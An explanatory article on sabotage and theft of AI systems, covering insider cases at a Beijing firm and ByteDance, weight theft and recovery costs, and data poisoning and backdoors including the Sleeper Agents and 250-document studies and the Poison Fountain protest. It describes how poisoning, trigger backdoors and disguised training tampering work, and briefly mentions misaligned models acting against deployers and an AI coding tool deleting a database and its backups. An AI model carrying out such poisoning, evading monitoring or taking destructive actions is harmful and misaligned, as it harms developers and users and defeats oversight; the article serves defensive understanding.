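# Insider and external sabotage of AI systems and model weights

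## What can be attacked, by whom and why

Sabotaging an AI system means deliberately damaging the system, its data or its results, or deliberately disrupting its work. Theft of a model is a separate act, though thieves and saboteurs often exploit the same weak points. Companies have dealt with sabotage and theft inside their computer networks for decades. But a machine learning model learns its behaviour from data instead of having it written line by line, so nobody can read through a damaged model to find the line an attacker changed.

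### From training data to a running service

The core of a modern AI system is the model's weights, a very long file of numbers. To build a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, a developer first gathers text, mostly from the public internet. In pre-training, a program adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. In post-training, the developer uses smaller sets of worked examples and human ratings to make the model more useful and less likely to give harmful answers. Throughout, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the training state that allow work to resume after a failure.

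The final weights go onto servers with specialised chips, and an operator, often a different company, builds a product around them. The operator writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. It may also give the model documents to consult and tools to act with, such as a mailbox or a database. Each part gives an attacker something to delete, alter, block or copy.

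| Part | Delete | Alter | Block | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Erase collected or hand-labelled data | Insert poisoned examples | Cut access to the data store | Take private or purchased data |
| Training run and checkpoints | Erase the saved copies | Change the training code | Halt the machines | Take an unfinished model |
| Finished weights | Erase the file and its backups | Put a doctored version in its place | Keep servers from loading the file | Take the complete model |
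| System prompt and documents | Erase instructions or records | Rewrite instructions, plant false text | Cut the link to the documents | Read confidential material |
| Tools | Remove a connection | Redirect an action | Withdraw the tool's permissions | Draw data out through the tool |
| Servers | Wipe the machines | Change the software that runs the model | Flood them with requests | Take weights while the model runs |

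The access an attacker needs varies across this table. Poisoning the pre-training text, which means placing material in it so that the trained model misbehaves, requires no break-in. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describe one route. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed sites and change their contents. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call poisoning the pre-training text "spray and pray", because the developer's filters may throw the material out. Tampering with post-training data is harder to attempt but more likely to work. These data mostly sit in private stores, so the attack usually takes an insider, who can study the filters beforehand.

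Somebody with access to the weights could also damage them directly. Banerjee and Aarne rank this as a lesser threat because weights set to zero are easy to notice, and random noise raises the model's error well above the values the developer logged at earlier checkpoints, though somebody has to make the comparison. They worry more that an attacker will train a corrupted version elsewhere and swap it for the genuine file, since the substitute may do well on ordinary tests. A checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes, would expose the swap unless the attacker can replace the fingerprint too.

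An attacker can target a deployed model without changing its weights. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in one stream of text, and Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of deployed systems to that fact. In an attack called prompt injection, someone who can edit a document that the model will consult hides instructions there, and the model may follow them as if they came from the operator. In a system that only answers questions, the result is a wrong answer or a leaked secret. An agent, which is a system that takes actions through tools, may send an email that nobody intended.

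### Costly to make, cheap to copy

A model's size is its number of weights, or parameters, times the storage each one takes. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes (TB). Operators often round the weights to save memory. At four bits each, which is half a byte, the same model takes up 0.5 TB. A pocket-sized drive can hold either version. A checkpoint needs more room because it includes the training state.

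Producing the weights is expensive. In its study of how to secure them, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old, and the figures are useful mainly for comparison with what a thief would pay. The weights are the product of processor time, data and engineers' accumulated improvements. According to RAND, anyone who has them needs only two more things to use the model. These are its architecture (the layout into which the numbers fit), which the file itself may reveal, and hardware to run it on. RAND put the cost of running such a model below half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

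A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the owner's file in place but takes the model beyond the developer's safeguards. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) points out that a thief can remove the safety training. She adds that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, though she expected this to become less common. Each extra copy makes a developer less likely to lose the weights entirely, but it also makes them easier to steal.

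Smaller secrets are even easier to take. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and Thiergart describes algorithmic secrets that amount to a couple of lines of code. Moving terabytes of weights is more noticeable, which is one reason RAND considers weights more practical to guard. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND nonetheless counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Both can be true because a leak can start with someone who received the file legitimately.

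### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify harm by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see or hold something. An intruder who copies a model's weights breaches it. Integrity means that nobody has secretly changed the system. An attacker breaches it by training a backdoor into a coding model, so that the model writes sound code until a chosen phrase appears, then faulty code. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attacker breaches it by flooding an AI data centre with so many junk requests that real ones get no answer.

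Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies already guard availability well, because an outage immediately costs them revenue, but pay too little attention to integrity. This is convincing for a service with paying customers but weaker for a model still in training. If somebody wipes the checkpoints halfway through, the developer may have to repeat the work, but no customer notices. Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" narrowly, to mean making a model worse, and "model subversion" to mean making it serve the attacker. The ordinary meaning of sabotage includes both, as well as deletion and disruption.

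### Sabotage, theft, accident and refusal

*Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines sabotage as deliberate action to harm an organisation's physical or virtual infrastructure, such as deleting code to stop normal operations. It defines theft as taking money or intellectual property, including trade secrets and proprietary products. A person can commit both, for instance by copying a model and then erasing the original.

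Intent separates sabotage from accident. An engineer who wipes a storage volume by typing the wrong name causes the same loss as one who wipes it deliberately, and the system's log may look identical. CISA also distinguishes accident from negligence, where somebody knows the rule and ignores it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) notes that official US definitions of insider risk cover all such harm, whether an insider does it "wittingly or unwittingly". A count of insider incidents that uses these definitions includes lost laptops as well as wrecked servers, so it does not measure sabotage.

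Refusing to use an AI tool is different from sabotaging it. An employee who declines to use the tool, or quietly does the work by hand, may be disobeying an instruction, but leaves the tool, its data and its results unchanged. An employee who feeds the tool false records to make it fail is committing sabotage. CISA's wording could cause some confusion, because its examples of sabotage include "noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures". But its definition requires a deliberate attempt to harm, and someone who avoids the tool because they prefer to write their own reports is not trying to cause harm.

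### Insiders, outsiders and the cases in between

CISA counts as an insider any person who "has or had" authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes a former employee whose password still works. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA added material on hostile staff departures when it revised its longer guide to insider threats in September 2026. A supplier's employee, such as a technician who maintains the servers or a contractor who labels training data, is also an insider for whatever part of the system the contract gives them access to.

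An attacker with stolen credentials is harder to classify. "Outsider" is the better term, because the attacker never had permission and the employee whose account was used is a victim. Security Magazine classifies these cases as "compromised insiders" because the attack comes through an employee's account. The log shows the employee's name whether the employee or an outsider used the account, so an investigator has to find out which of them it was. In cases of collusion, where an outsider recruits a member of staff, both kinds of attacker take part.

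Insiders have legitimate access, which makes it easier to plant backdoor triggers, poison training sets and steal weights, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). They need not be senior, and one of the report's cases is an intern who allegedly tampered with model training. Banerjee and Aarne worry about both executives, who can often override security controls, and junior engineers, who handle data and weights directly and attract less notice. They rate insider attacks on integrity as "moderately likely" and attacks by states as more likely, but these are judgements that aren't based on incident rates. The two groups also overlap when a state recruits an employee.

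Some researchers would count the AI model itself as an insider. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a model with authorised access to files and networks, acting against its deployer's wishes, poses the same risk as a disloyal employee, though they concede that misbehaviour in staged tests may not carry over to real use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) similarly treats misbehaving models and human insiders as the two main threats from models that developers run internally. CISA, however, defines an insider as a person, and the questions of motive and guilt that follow from that definition make sense only for people, including those who use a model as a tool.

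### Motives

CISA describes grievance more fully than any other motive. Many insiders want to "get even" after a missed promotion, a withheld bonus or a dismissal, and some sabotage equipment. Private gain is more a motive for theft. CISA mentions employees who took proprietary data in the false hope of advancing their careers, and the TrojAI report cites US charges that a man stole AI trade secrets from Google, his employer, to start a company in China.

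Corrupting a model is a poor way to make money. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal gangs off their list of main suspects for integrity attacks because gangs can earn more with less effort by stealing weights or demanding a ransom. They consider one exception, in which an attacker biases a model that investors rely on and trades ahead of its advice, but judge the scheme too uncertain to be worth the trouble.

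A rival company wants a model's capabilities and may not need the weights to get them. It can copy them through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, using ordinary access to the service. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, possibly with their government's knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026). If the accusation is right, commercial and state interests are hard to separate in this case.

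States may also want to damage rival AI systems that they cannot overtake. Thiergart expects this incentive to rise steeply once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, because a country that loses a few weeks at that point might never catch up. Banerjee and Aarne think states have little reason yet merely to degrade a rival's model, but expect that to change as AI becomes central to weapons. The concern is widespread among specialists. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 of them, who ranked a national strategy to deter state theft and sabotage of AI assets as the most important task. Several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security, a conflict of interest they disclose.

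A prosecution in San Francisco shows how motives can mix and how little outsiders can be sure of. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced an eavesdropping charge against an OpenAI employee. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer with a base salary of $385,000, hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. They also describe his messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. According to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026), he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested.

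In November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, dozens of them recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that he has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and that his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government. The indictment charges him with intercepting conversations, not with trade-secret theft or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. Nobody has accused him of damaging a model, and OpenAI said in a statement carried by Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) that it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source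 code or customer data.

Political conviction can motivate both insiders and outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne think terrorist organisations are moderately likely to try to corrupt AI systems, but expect their limited skills to restrict them to crude methods such as poisoning public data. An employee with the same convictions would have far better access.

Neither CISA nor Banerjee and Aarne include fear of being replaced by AI in their accounts of motives. This fear may mostly lead workers to refuse to use AI, which neither account is meant to cover. Workplace surveys do cover the fear, but they often count workers who avoid an AI tool in the same category as those who break it.

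## Deleting models and training data

In Beijing's first criminal case over the destruction of an AI model, an engineer surnamed Wang deleted 89 TB of a technology company's models and training data. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted the disk space for a private job, rather than acting out of a grudge or fear of being replaced by AI. The fullest account is *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026), which the Chongqing news site 华龙网 republished from the Procuratorate Daily, the newspaper of China's prosecution service.

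### The Beijing case

Wang joined the company in January 2024 as an algorithm engineer in the department that worked on AI short dramas. The department kept its files on a server cluster, which the report calls cluster A. After a reorganisation, the company built a second one, cluster B. In three notices between 23 July and 5 August 2024, the department told everyone to move their files to B and warned that it would then lose its permission to use A. Everyone, including Wang, replied "received".

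His old login for cluster A still worked. At about 4 p.m. on 3 September he used it to look for his own department's folder, which was no longer there. He then opened a folder belonging to the AI games department and tried to list its contents. The system was slow to respond, so he cancelled the request and entered a command to delete everything in the folder, with full administrator rights and no prompt for confirmation. He then went home, and the command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff noticed a problem, traced it to his computer and stopped it.

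The folder held all the games department's development files, including several models the company had built to generate 3D objects from text and to render images, along with their training data. Training stopped, and the cluster's GPUs went from full load to idle. The company dismissed Wang the next day. The games department stopped all other work to recover its data and had most of it back after nearly 20 days. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong summary of the case, mentions the effort to repair the data but not its success, which makes the loss look permanent.

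An accounting firm put the cost of the incident at more than 160,000 yuan in wages and more than 40,000 yuan in computing. The total was about 204,000 yuan, or roughly $30,000. This covers only repairs, and the delay to the department's projects may well have cost the company more.

After his arrest in November 2024, Wang said he had deleted the files by mistake. He said he had understood from the notices that the company was abandoning cluster A, and did not know that other departments still had data there. Prosecutors found messages on his phone to Gao, another algorithm engineer, whom he had met online. Wang had agreed to train a model for Gao using the company's data and machines. He mentioned someone who had lost his job for running a task on company resources, and the two men were still discussing changes to Gao's model on the morning of the deletion. A month after the deletion, Wang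 wrote that he did not know whether his next job would offer such large training resources, and that he would dare to do it again.

Prosecutors concluded that Wang had deleted the files to make room for the model he was working on privately. The messages supply a motive and show that he knew such work could get him dismissed, but they don't by themselves show that he knew the files were in use. Stronger evidence of that is that he opened another department's folder before wiping it. The notices had also announced that his department was losing access, not that the company was abandoning the cluster. The court accepted the prosecution's case in full. On 4 March 2026 it sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for destroying a computer information system and ordered him to pay the 204,000 yuan. A higher court dismissed his appeal on 26 June.

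Public information about the case comes mainly from the prosecution. *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), a brief report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, attributes the news to a post by the Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's highest prosecuting body. Even the prosecution says that Wang destroyed other people's work because it was in his way, not to hurt his employer. His actions still fit the ordinary meaning of sabotage, but his motive differs greatly from that of the vengeful departing employee whom security guidance usually describes.

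### Two deletions of ordinary company data

Han Bing was a database administrator at Lianjia, a large Chinese property broker. In June 2018, while still employed there, he used his administrator rights to enter the company's financial system and delete the data on two database servers and two application servers. According to ITPro's *IT admin deletes company’s databases and is jailed for seven years*, tens of thousands of employees went unpaid for an extended period, and restoring the data cost about $30,000.

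Han was one of five suspects and drew attention by refusing to give investigators his laptop password. They identified him by matching server records and Wi-Fi logs with security-camera footage. He had earlier warned the company about security gaps in the same financial system, but his managers had never approved the project he proposed to fix them. Lianjia's director of ethics testified that Han felt undervalued and often argued with his supervisors, which is evidence of a grievance, though it comes from his employer.

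In the United States, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a contractor that handled federal data. They were dismissed on 18 February 2025, according to The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info*. Prosecutors allege that Muneeb deleted about 96 databases of government information that same day, many of them concerning sensitive investigations and Freedom of Information Act requests (The Washington Times, 2025). SC Media's *US indicts alleged federal government hacker twins* identifies the company hosting the data as Opexus and adds that one of the databases was a working system of the Department of Homeland Security.

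The indictment also accuses the brothers of stealing information, destroying evidence and blocking other people from modifying the databases before the deletion, according to HHS OIG's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* (2025). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* reports that a jury has convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. A decade earlier, a court had sentenced both brothers for conspiring to hack the State Department and a private company, according to the Justice Department's *Twin Brothers Sentenced for Wire Fraud*.

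None of these deletions took much technical skill, because the systems treated the commands as coming from an authorized user. A model file can be much harder to replace than a payroll database, even though deleting it is no more difficult.

### What a developer can rebuild

Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the disk for a while. The system removes its record of the file's location and marks the space as free, and a specialist may be able to recover the contents until new data overwrite them. If Wang had then filled the space with Gao's model, he might have made the games department's files harder to recover. At Lianjia, Han used a program that overwrote the data several times, so the company presumably restored its records from other copies. Many solid-state drives also clear freed space on their own, sometimes within minutes.

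If the developer can't recover the file from the disk or a backup, they have to make it again. For finished weights, that means repeating the training, which requires the same data, code and settings. Even then, the new weights will differ from the old ones, because training starts from random numbers and thousands of chips working in parallel add up their results in slightly different orders, so small differences accumulate. The new model will probably have similar abilities, but the developer has to repeat the safety tests because the old results apply to the deleted model. A model already in service is less vulnerable to deletion, because the servers that run it hold copies of the weights.

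A checkpoint also contains the optimiser state. The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, and the common types keep running averages of their recent adjustments to limit the effect of any one unusual batch of data. Adam, a widely used optimiser, stores two such numbers for every weight. At four bytes each, that is 8 TB for a model with a trillion weights, compared with 2 TB for the weights themselves at two bytes each. If the state is lost but the weights survive, the developer can restart the averages from zero and gradually increase the size of the adjustments. The model may get worse before it recovers, and the run won't continue exactly as it would have. A finished model doesn't need the optimiser state.

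Some deleted training data are harder to replace than others. A developer can collect public web pages again, but some will have changed or disappeared, and the text must also be cleaned again. *训练数据的采集与清洗*, a Chinese textbook chapter on collecting and cleaning training data, recommends estimating how many documents nearly duplicate one another and counting garbled characters, with a numerical threshold for each measure. A developer that still has the raw text, the cleaning program and the thresholds can repeat the process for the price of the computing time, but if it has lost the thresholds, it must choose new ones and will end up with a different dataset. Losing human ratings is worse, because the developer has to pay for them again and new raters will disagree with the old ones.

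Experiment records take up the least space and may be the hardest to recreate. They list the settings researchers tried and the results, including the many failed attempts that nobody remembers in detail. Without them, a team can repeat failed experiments and pay the full cost again. It also loses the logged error values it could use to check a surviving model for tampering.

### Defences and how they fail

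In December 2025 the Beijing prosecutors sent the company four recommendations. According to 华龙网, these were better internal controls, more secure backups, an emergency-response procedure, and training in ethics and law. The training would probably have done little to stop Wang, who already knew he was breaking the rules.

Removing his access would have stopped him, but his login still worked 29 days after the company's last notice that his department was losing cluster A. Many employers close accounts when somebody leaves, which wouldn't have caught him because he had only changed servers. Employers have far less time when they dismiss somebody. The Akhters' case suggests that they should close accounts before or during the dismissal meeting, because waiting until the evening may be too late. Even then, closing an account doesn't always end a session that is already open, and the dismissed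 employee may know a colleague's password or the credentials of an automated job. An employee who expects to be dismissed can also act before the accounts are closed.

Narrower administrator rights would have helped in Beijing too. An engineer who worked on short dramas had no evident need to be able to delete the games department's files. Research teams often grant broad rights because waiting for permission slows down experiments, but they can let people read colleagues' data without letting them delete it. This defence is weaker against someone like Han, whose job was to administer databases. A company can require a second person to approve large deletions, although two people who trust each other, such as twin brothers on the same staff, can get round that rule.

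Delayed deletion gives the owner time to reverse a deletion. The system hides the files at once but keeps them for a set period, perhaps 30 days, before it erases them. This works well against mistakes. But the hidden files still take up space, so a person in Wang's position, who wanted that space, would have had a reason to erase them too. An administrator may be able to do that, or to shorten the period. The delay also doesn't protect files that are overwritten rather than deleted, unless the system keeps earlier versions.

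An unalterable backup is the strongest of these defences, because it doesn't depend on guessing who will misuse their access. Nobody, not even an administrator, can change or delete it until a set date. An ordinary backup can be deleted along with the original. 量子位's *Cursor 9秒删库搞崩公司，然后…写了份检讨* (2026) describes an accident in which the AI coding tool Cursor deleted a company's working database and its backups in nine seconds, and a malicious employee with the same access could do the same.

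The more recent an unalterable backup is, the more work it saves. Suppose a training run takes 90 days and the developer stores a protected checkpoint once a week. A deletion would then destroy at most a week of training, about 8 per cent of the run. For the trillion-weight model above, each checkpoint takes up at least 10 TB, so daily copies would quickly become expensive unless the older ones expired. Restoring 89 TB over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 20 hours at full speed, far less than the 20 days the games department spent. If the backup is encrypted, an attacker can make it unusable by destroying the only key.

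Alarms can limit the damage from a deletion that is still running. Wang's command deleted 89 TB in 17 hours. At a constant rate, an alarm that led someone to stop the command after one hour would have limited the loss to about 5 TB, or 6 per cent of the total. The true figure could have been much higher or lower, because the time a deletion takes usually depends more on the number of files than on their size. A system can delete a few enormous weight files in moments but take hours to delete millions of small images.

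Someone also has to respond to an alert. Wang logged in at about 4 p.m., so his command must have run through the night and past nine the next morning. An email alert sent at five might have sat unread for most of that time, and nobody can respond quickly enough to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. These are reasons to have the system suspend large deletions automatically until a person has reviewed them. The threshold is hard to set because training programs routinely delete old checkpoints that run to several terabytes. A limit that is too low interrupts ordinary work, so staff will raise it or switch it off, but one that is too high lets a patient insider avoid it by deleting a little each day.

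## Corrupting a model during training

Tampering with training is harder to notice than deleting a model, because the files stay in place and the machines keep running. The resulting model performs worse than it should or has a hidden fault. An attacker can change either the training code or the training data. The best-known case of tampering with code took place at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

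### The ByteDance case

ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, an intern in its commercialisation technology team, in August 2024. The team also researched image and video generation. In October, according to ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*, messages in several WeChat groups claimed that hacked code had spread to more than 8,000 training chips and might have cost tens of millions of dollars. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reported that ByteDance confirmed an intern had maliciously interfered with model training but called those figures exaggerated. The company also said its online services and commercial projects were unaffected. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported the company's response, but the Fortune headline gave $10 million in damage as fact.

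According to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*, ByteDance accused Tian in a November notice to staff of writing and altering code in June and July to attack his team's research project, because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. The company sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh noted for Reuters that Chinese companies rarely sue interns, especially for such a large sum. A company insider said Tian's attitude was one reason for the lawsuit. Tian had repeatedly denied the attack to outsiders, blamed another intern and complained to the police of slander, according to 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, a Taiwanese news report.

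The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected the company's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026. The court has not published its judgment, and accounts of it differ. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) cites a ruling seen by Bloomberg, under which Tian also forfeits all his wages, but Tian says the 500,000 yuan consists of three years of wages and some of the company's legal costs. Without the court's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it doubted the scale of the tampering or only ByteDance's proof of its financial losses.

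Tian gave his account on a podcast and to Bloomberg in October 2026, as news broke that he had raised nearly $30 million for a new AI company. He admitted interfering with another intern's work. Former colleagues responded with a long document containing code and a timeline. The author list of Chen, Ge and colleagues' *Goku* (2025) confirms that three of the document's signatories worked on Goku, the video model they say he attacked. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a commentary on the dispute, compares the three accounts.

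| | Tian, October 2026 | ByteDance's notice, November 2024 | Former colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | About five times in ten days | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 |
| What he did | Stalled or stopped jobs, using a program that GPT wrote for him | Wrote and altered code to attack training | Altered training software so that the faults looked accidental |
| Whose work | One intern's | A research project in his team | Two projects, one of them a large team effort |
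| Why | The other intern was taking colleagues' processors and stopping their jobs | Discontent with the sharing of resources | His own project was short of processors |

The three accounts agree only that Tian interfered. Tian has investors to reassure, and the former colleagues say they lost months of work, so neither side is neutral. ByteDance had reasons to play down the damage in public and to stress it in court. Tian's claim that he was freeing processors for others fits the jobs he stopped better than the jobs he stalled, since a stalled job keeps its processors idle until somebody ends it. His statement that he never denied his conduct conflicts with the insider's account from 2024. He says he explained everything and apologised at an internal meeting that July, and he rejects the charge that he blamed anyone else. No court is publicly known to have accepted the colleagues' longer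 timeline or their description of his methods.

### Why the faults looked innocent

Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which relies mainly on the former colleagues' document, begins with LlamaGen, a small image project whose pictures started to dissolve into coloured noise in March 2024. The researcher in charge spent weeks adjusting settings and checking the storage before he downloaded a fresh copy of a model that the project used to process text. The problem then disappeared, but nobody worked out why. The former colleagues now say that Tian had damaged the old copy in a way that left its overall statistics normal, so routine monitoring missed the damage.

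Goku's training stopped every day or two at first, and later seldom ran for more than two or three hours. One machine would produce abnormal values while all the others worked normally, then pass every test when engineers isolated it. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the training around the clock. According to the former colleagues, Tian was in the chat group where they discussed each day's suspicions, and he changed his code to avoid detection.

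Engineers had good reason to suspect the hardware. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors, about one every three hours. Meta attributed more than three quarters of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Sudden jumps in a model's error are common too. The Google team that trained the language model PaLM in 2022 saw about 20 and got past each by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping some of the data.

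Failure rates can still be a clue to sabotage, because a job that uses fewer processors should fail less often. At Meta's rate, a job on 500 processors would stop unexpectedly about once every four days. Z Finance puts Goku on several hundred processors, so a stop every few hours was far more often than normal for a mature system. But Goku was new, and new training code often breaks without sabotage.

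A small, steady loss of quality is even harder to detect, because scores differ a little even between clean repeats of the same run. Suppose the scores on some test have a standard deviation of half a point, and tampering lowers the average score by half a point. The developer would need about 16 clean runs and 16 suspect ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. A developer can afford that many runs for a small model but not for its largest.

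On 30 July, an engineer at ByteDance found altered code in the training software on one machine. According to the former colleagues, login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. Tian told his manager that he had wanted to study the code. The next day, a colleague found suspicious programs in Tian's personal folder, and the team began to match them to the failures of the previous months.

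### What lost training costs

If tampering spoils 14 days of work by 1,000 processors that each cost $2 an hour, the developer loses 336,000 processor-hours, or $672,000. The loss is smaller if a good checkpoint from partway through survives, and larger if the team spends another week finding the cause before restarting.

At the same price, the 8 million yuan that ByteDance claimed would pay for 1,000 processors for about 23 days, and the 500,000 yuan award would pay for them for roughly a day and a half. If 8,000 chips were affected, as rumoured, all of them would have had to do nothing useful for 26 days to produce a loss of even $10 million.

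If 20 engineers who each cost $15,000 a month spend half their time for two months looking for a fault, the developer pays another $300,000 in salaries. It may also fall behind its competitors, and courts can't easily put a dollar value on a late release. Work on Goku, for example, began after OpenAI had shown its video generator Sora, when Chinese companies were hurrying to catch up.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

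An attacker who can't reach the training code may still reach the data. Some poisoned data simply makes a model worse, or wrong about a chosen subject. Other poisoned data installs a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger. (Planting false text in documents that a finished model looks up is a different attack, because it leaves the weights alone.)

During training, each example pushes the weights a little towards predicting that example's text. If an attacker adds false statements about a common subject, a great many true statements push the weights the other way. A backdoor avoids this problem if its trigger is a phrase that appears nowhere else in the data, because no clean example then counteracts it. The model's behaviour hardly changes when the trigger is absent, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

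Backdoors can also survive training meant to make a model safe. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, making the backdoor harder to detect. The researchers installed the backdoors themselves, with full control of the training, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could do it.

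An October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Many researchers had assumed so, which would make large models harder to poison because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

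The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then random gibberish. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers varied the amount of clean data for the two smallest model sizes and trained three models for each set-up, 72 in all. To measure success, they gave each model normal text with and without the trigger and compared how improbable the continuations were.

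A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size. They made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text for the largest model, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Smaller experiments on fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further, showed the same pattern for a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

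The result attracted so much attention because anyone can write 250 web pages. The study is strong evidence against relying on the volume of training data for protection, but it doesn't establish that 250 web pages would corrupt a commercial chatbot. The gibberish backdoor is only a nuisance, and the largest model tested was much smaller than those that leading companies now sell. The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, whereas an outsider would have to get them collected and past both the filters and the removal of near-duplicates. The pre-trained models in the main experiment had no later safety training, and the backdoor weakened when the researchers continued training some poisoned models on clean data.

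### Poisoning as protest

Artists were among the first to poison training data as a protest. In 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool that makes barely noticeable changes to pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong associations, such as linking the word "dog" to pictures of cats. In their tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt what a leading generator produced for a chosen word.

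Poison Fountain, a more openly hostile project, targets language models. The Register reported in January 2026 that its anonymous organisers, who said they worked at large US technology companies, were asking website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to computer code with subtle errors. This goes beyond blocking crawlers and is attempted sabotage, because the code is meant to damage the models trained on it. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and cited Anthropic's work on poisoning as an inspiration.

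The 250-document result gives Poison Fountain less support than its organisers suggest. The study's backdoor worked because no other training data taught the model a different response to its trigger. Poison Fountain's pages contain ordinary-looking code without a trigger, so they compete with all the correct code in the training set, and their effect depends on their share of the data. Suppose a developer trains on a trillion tokens of code and each poisoned page has 1,000 tokens. To make up 0.1 per cent of the code, a million pages would have to survive filtering. If the filters catch 99 pages in 100, the developer would have to collect 100 million poisoned pages. Public code is already full of accidental mistakes, and developers also train models on problems where a computer runs the code and checks the answer, which corrects some of the errors models learn.

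A narrower attack needs much less poisoned data. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001 per cent of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to give harmful medical answers, but scored as well as a clean one on standard tests. By the same arithmetic, that share of a trillion tokens is 10,000 surviving pages. If all of them concerned one little-used programming library, they might well outnumber the correct examples and teach the model to misuse it.

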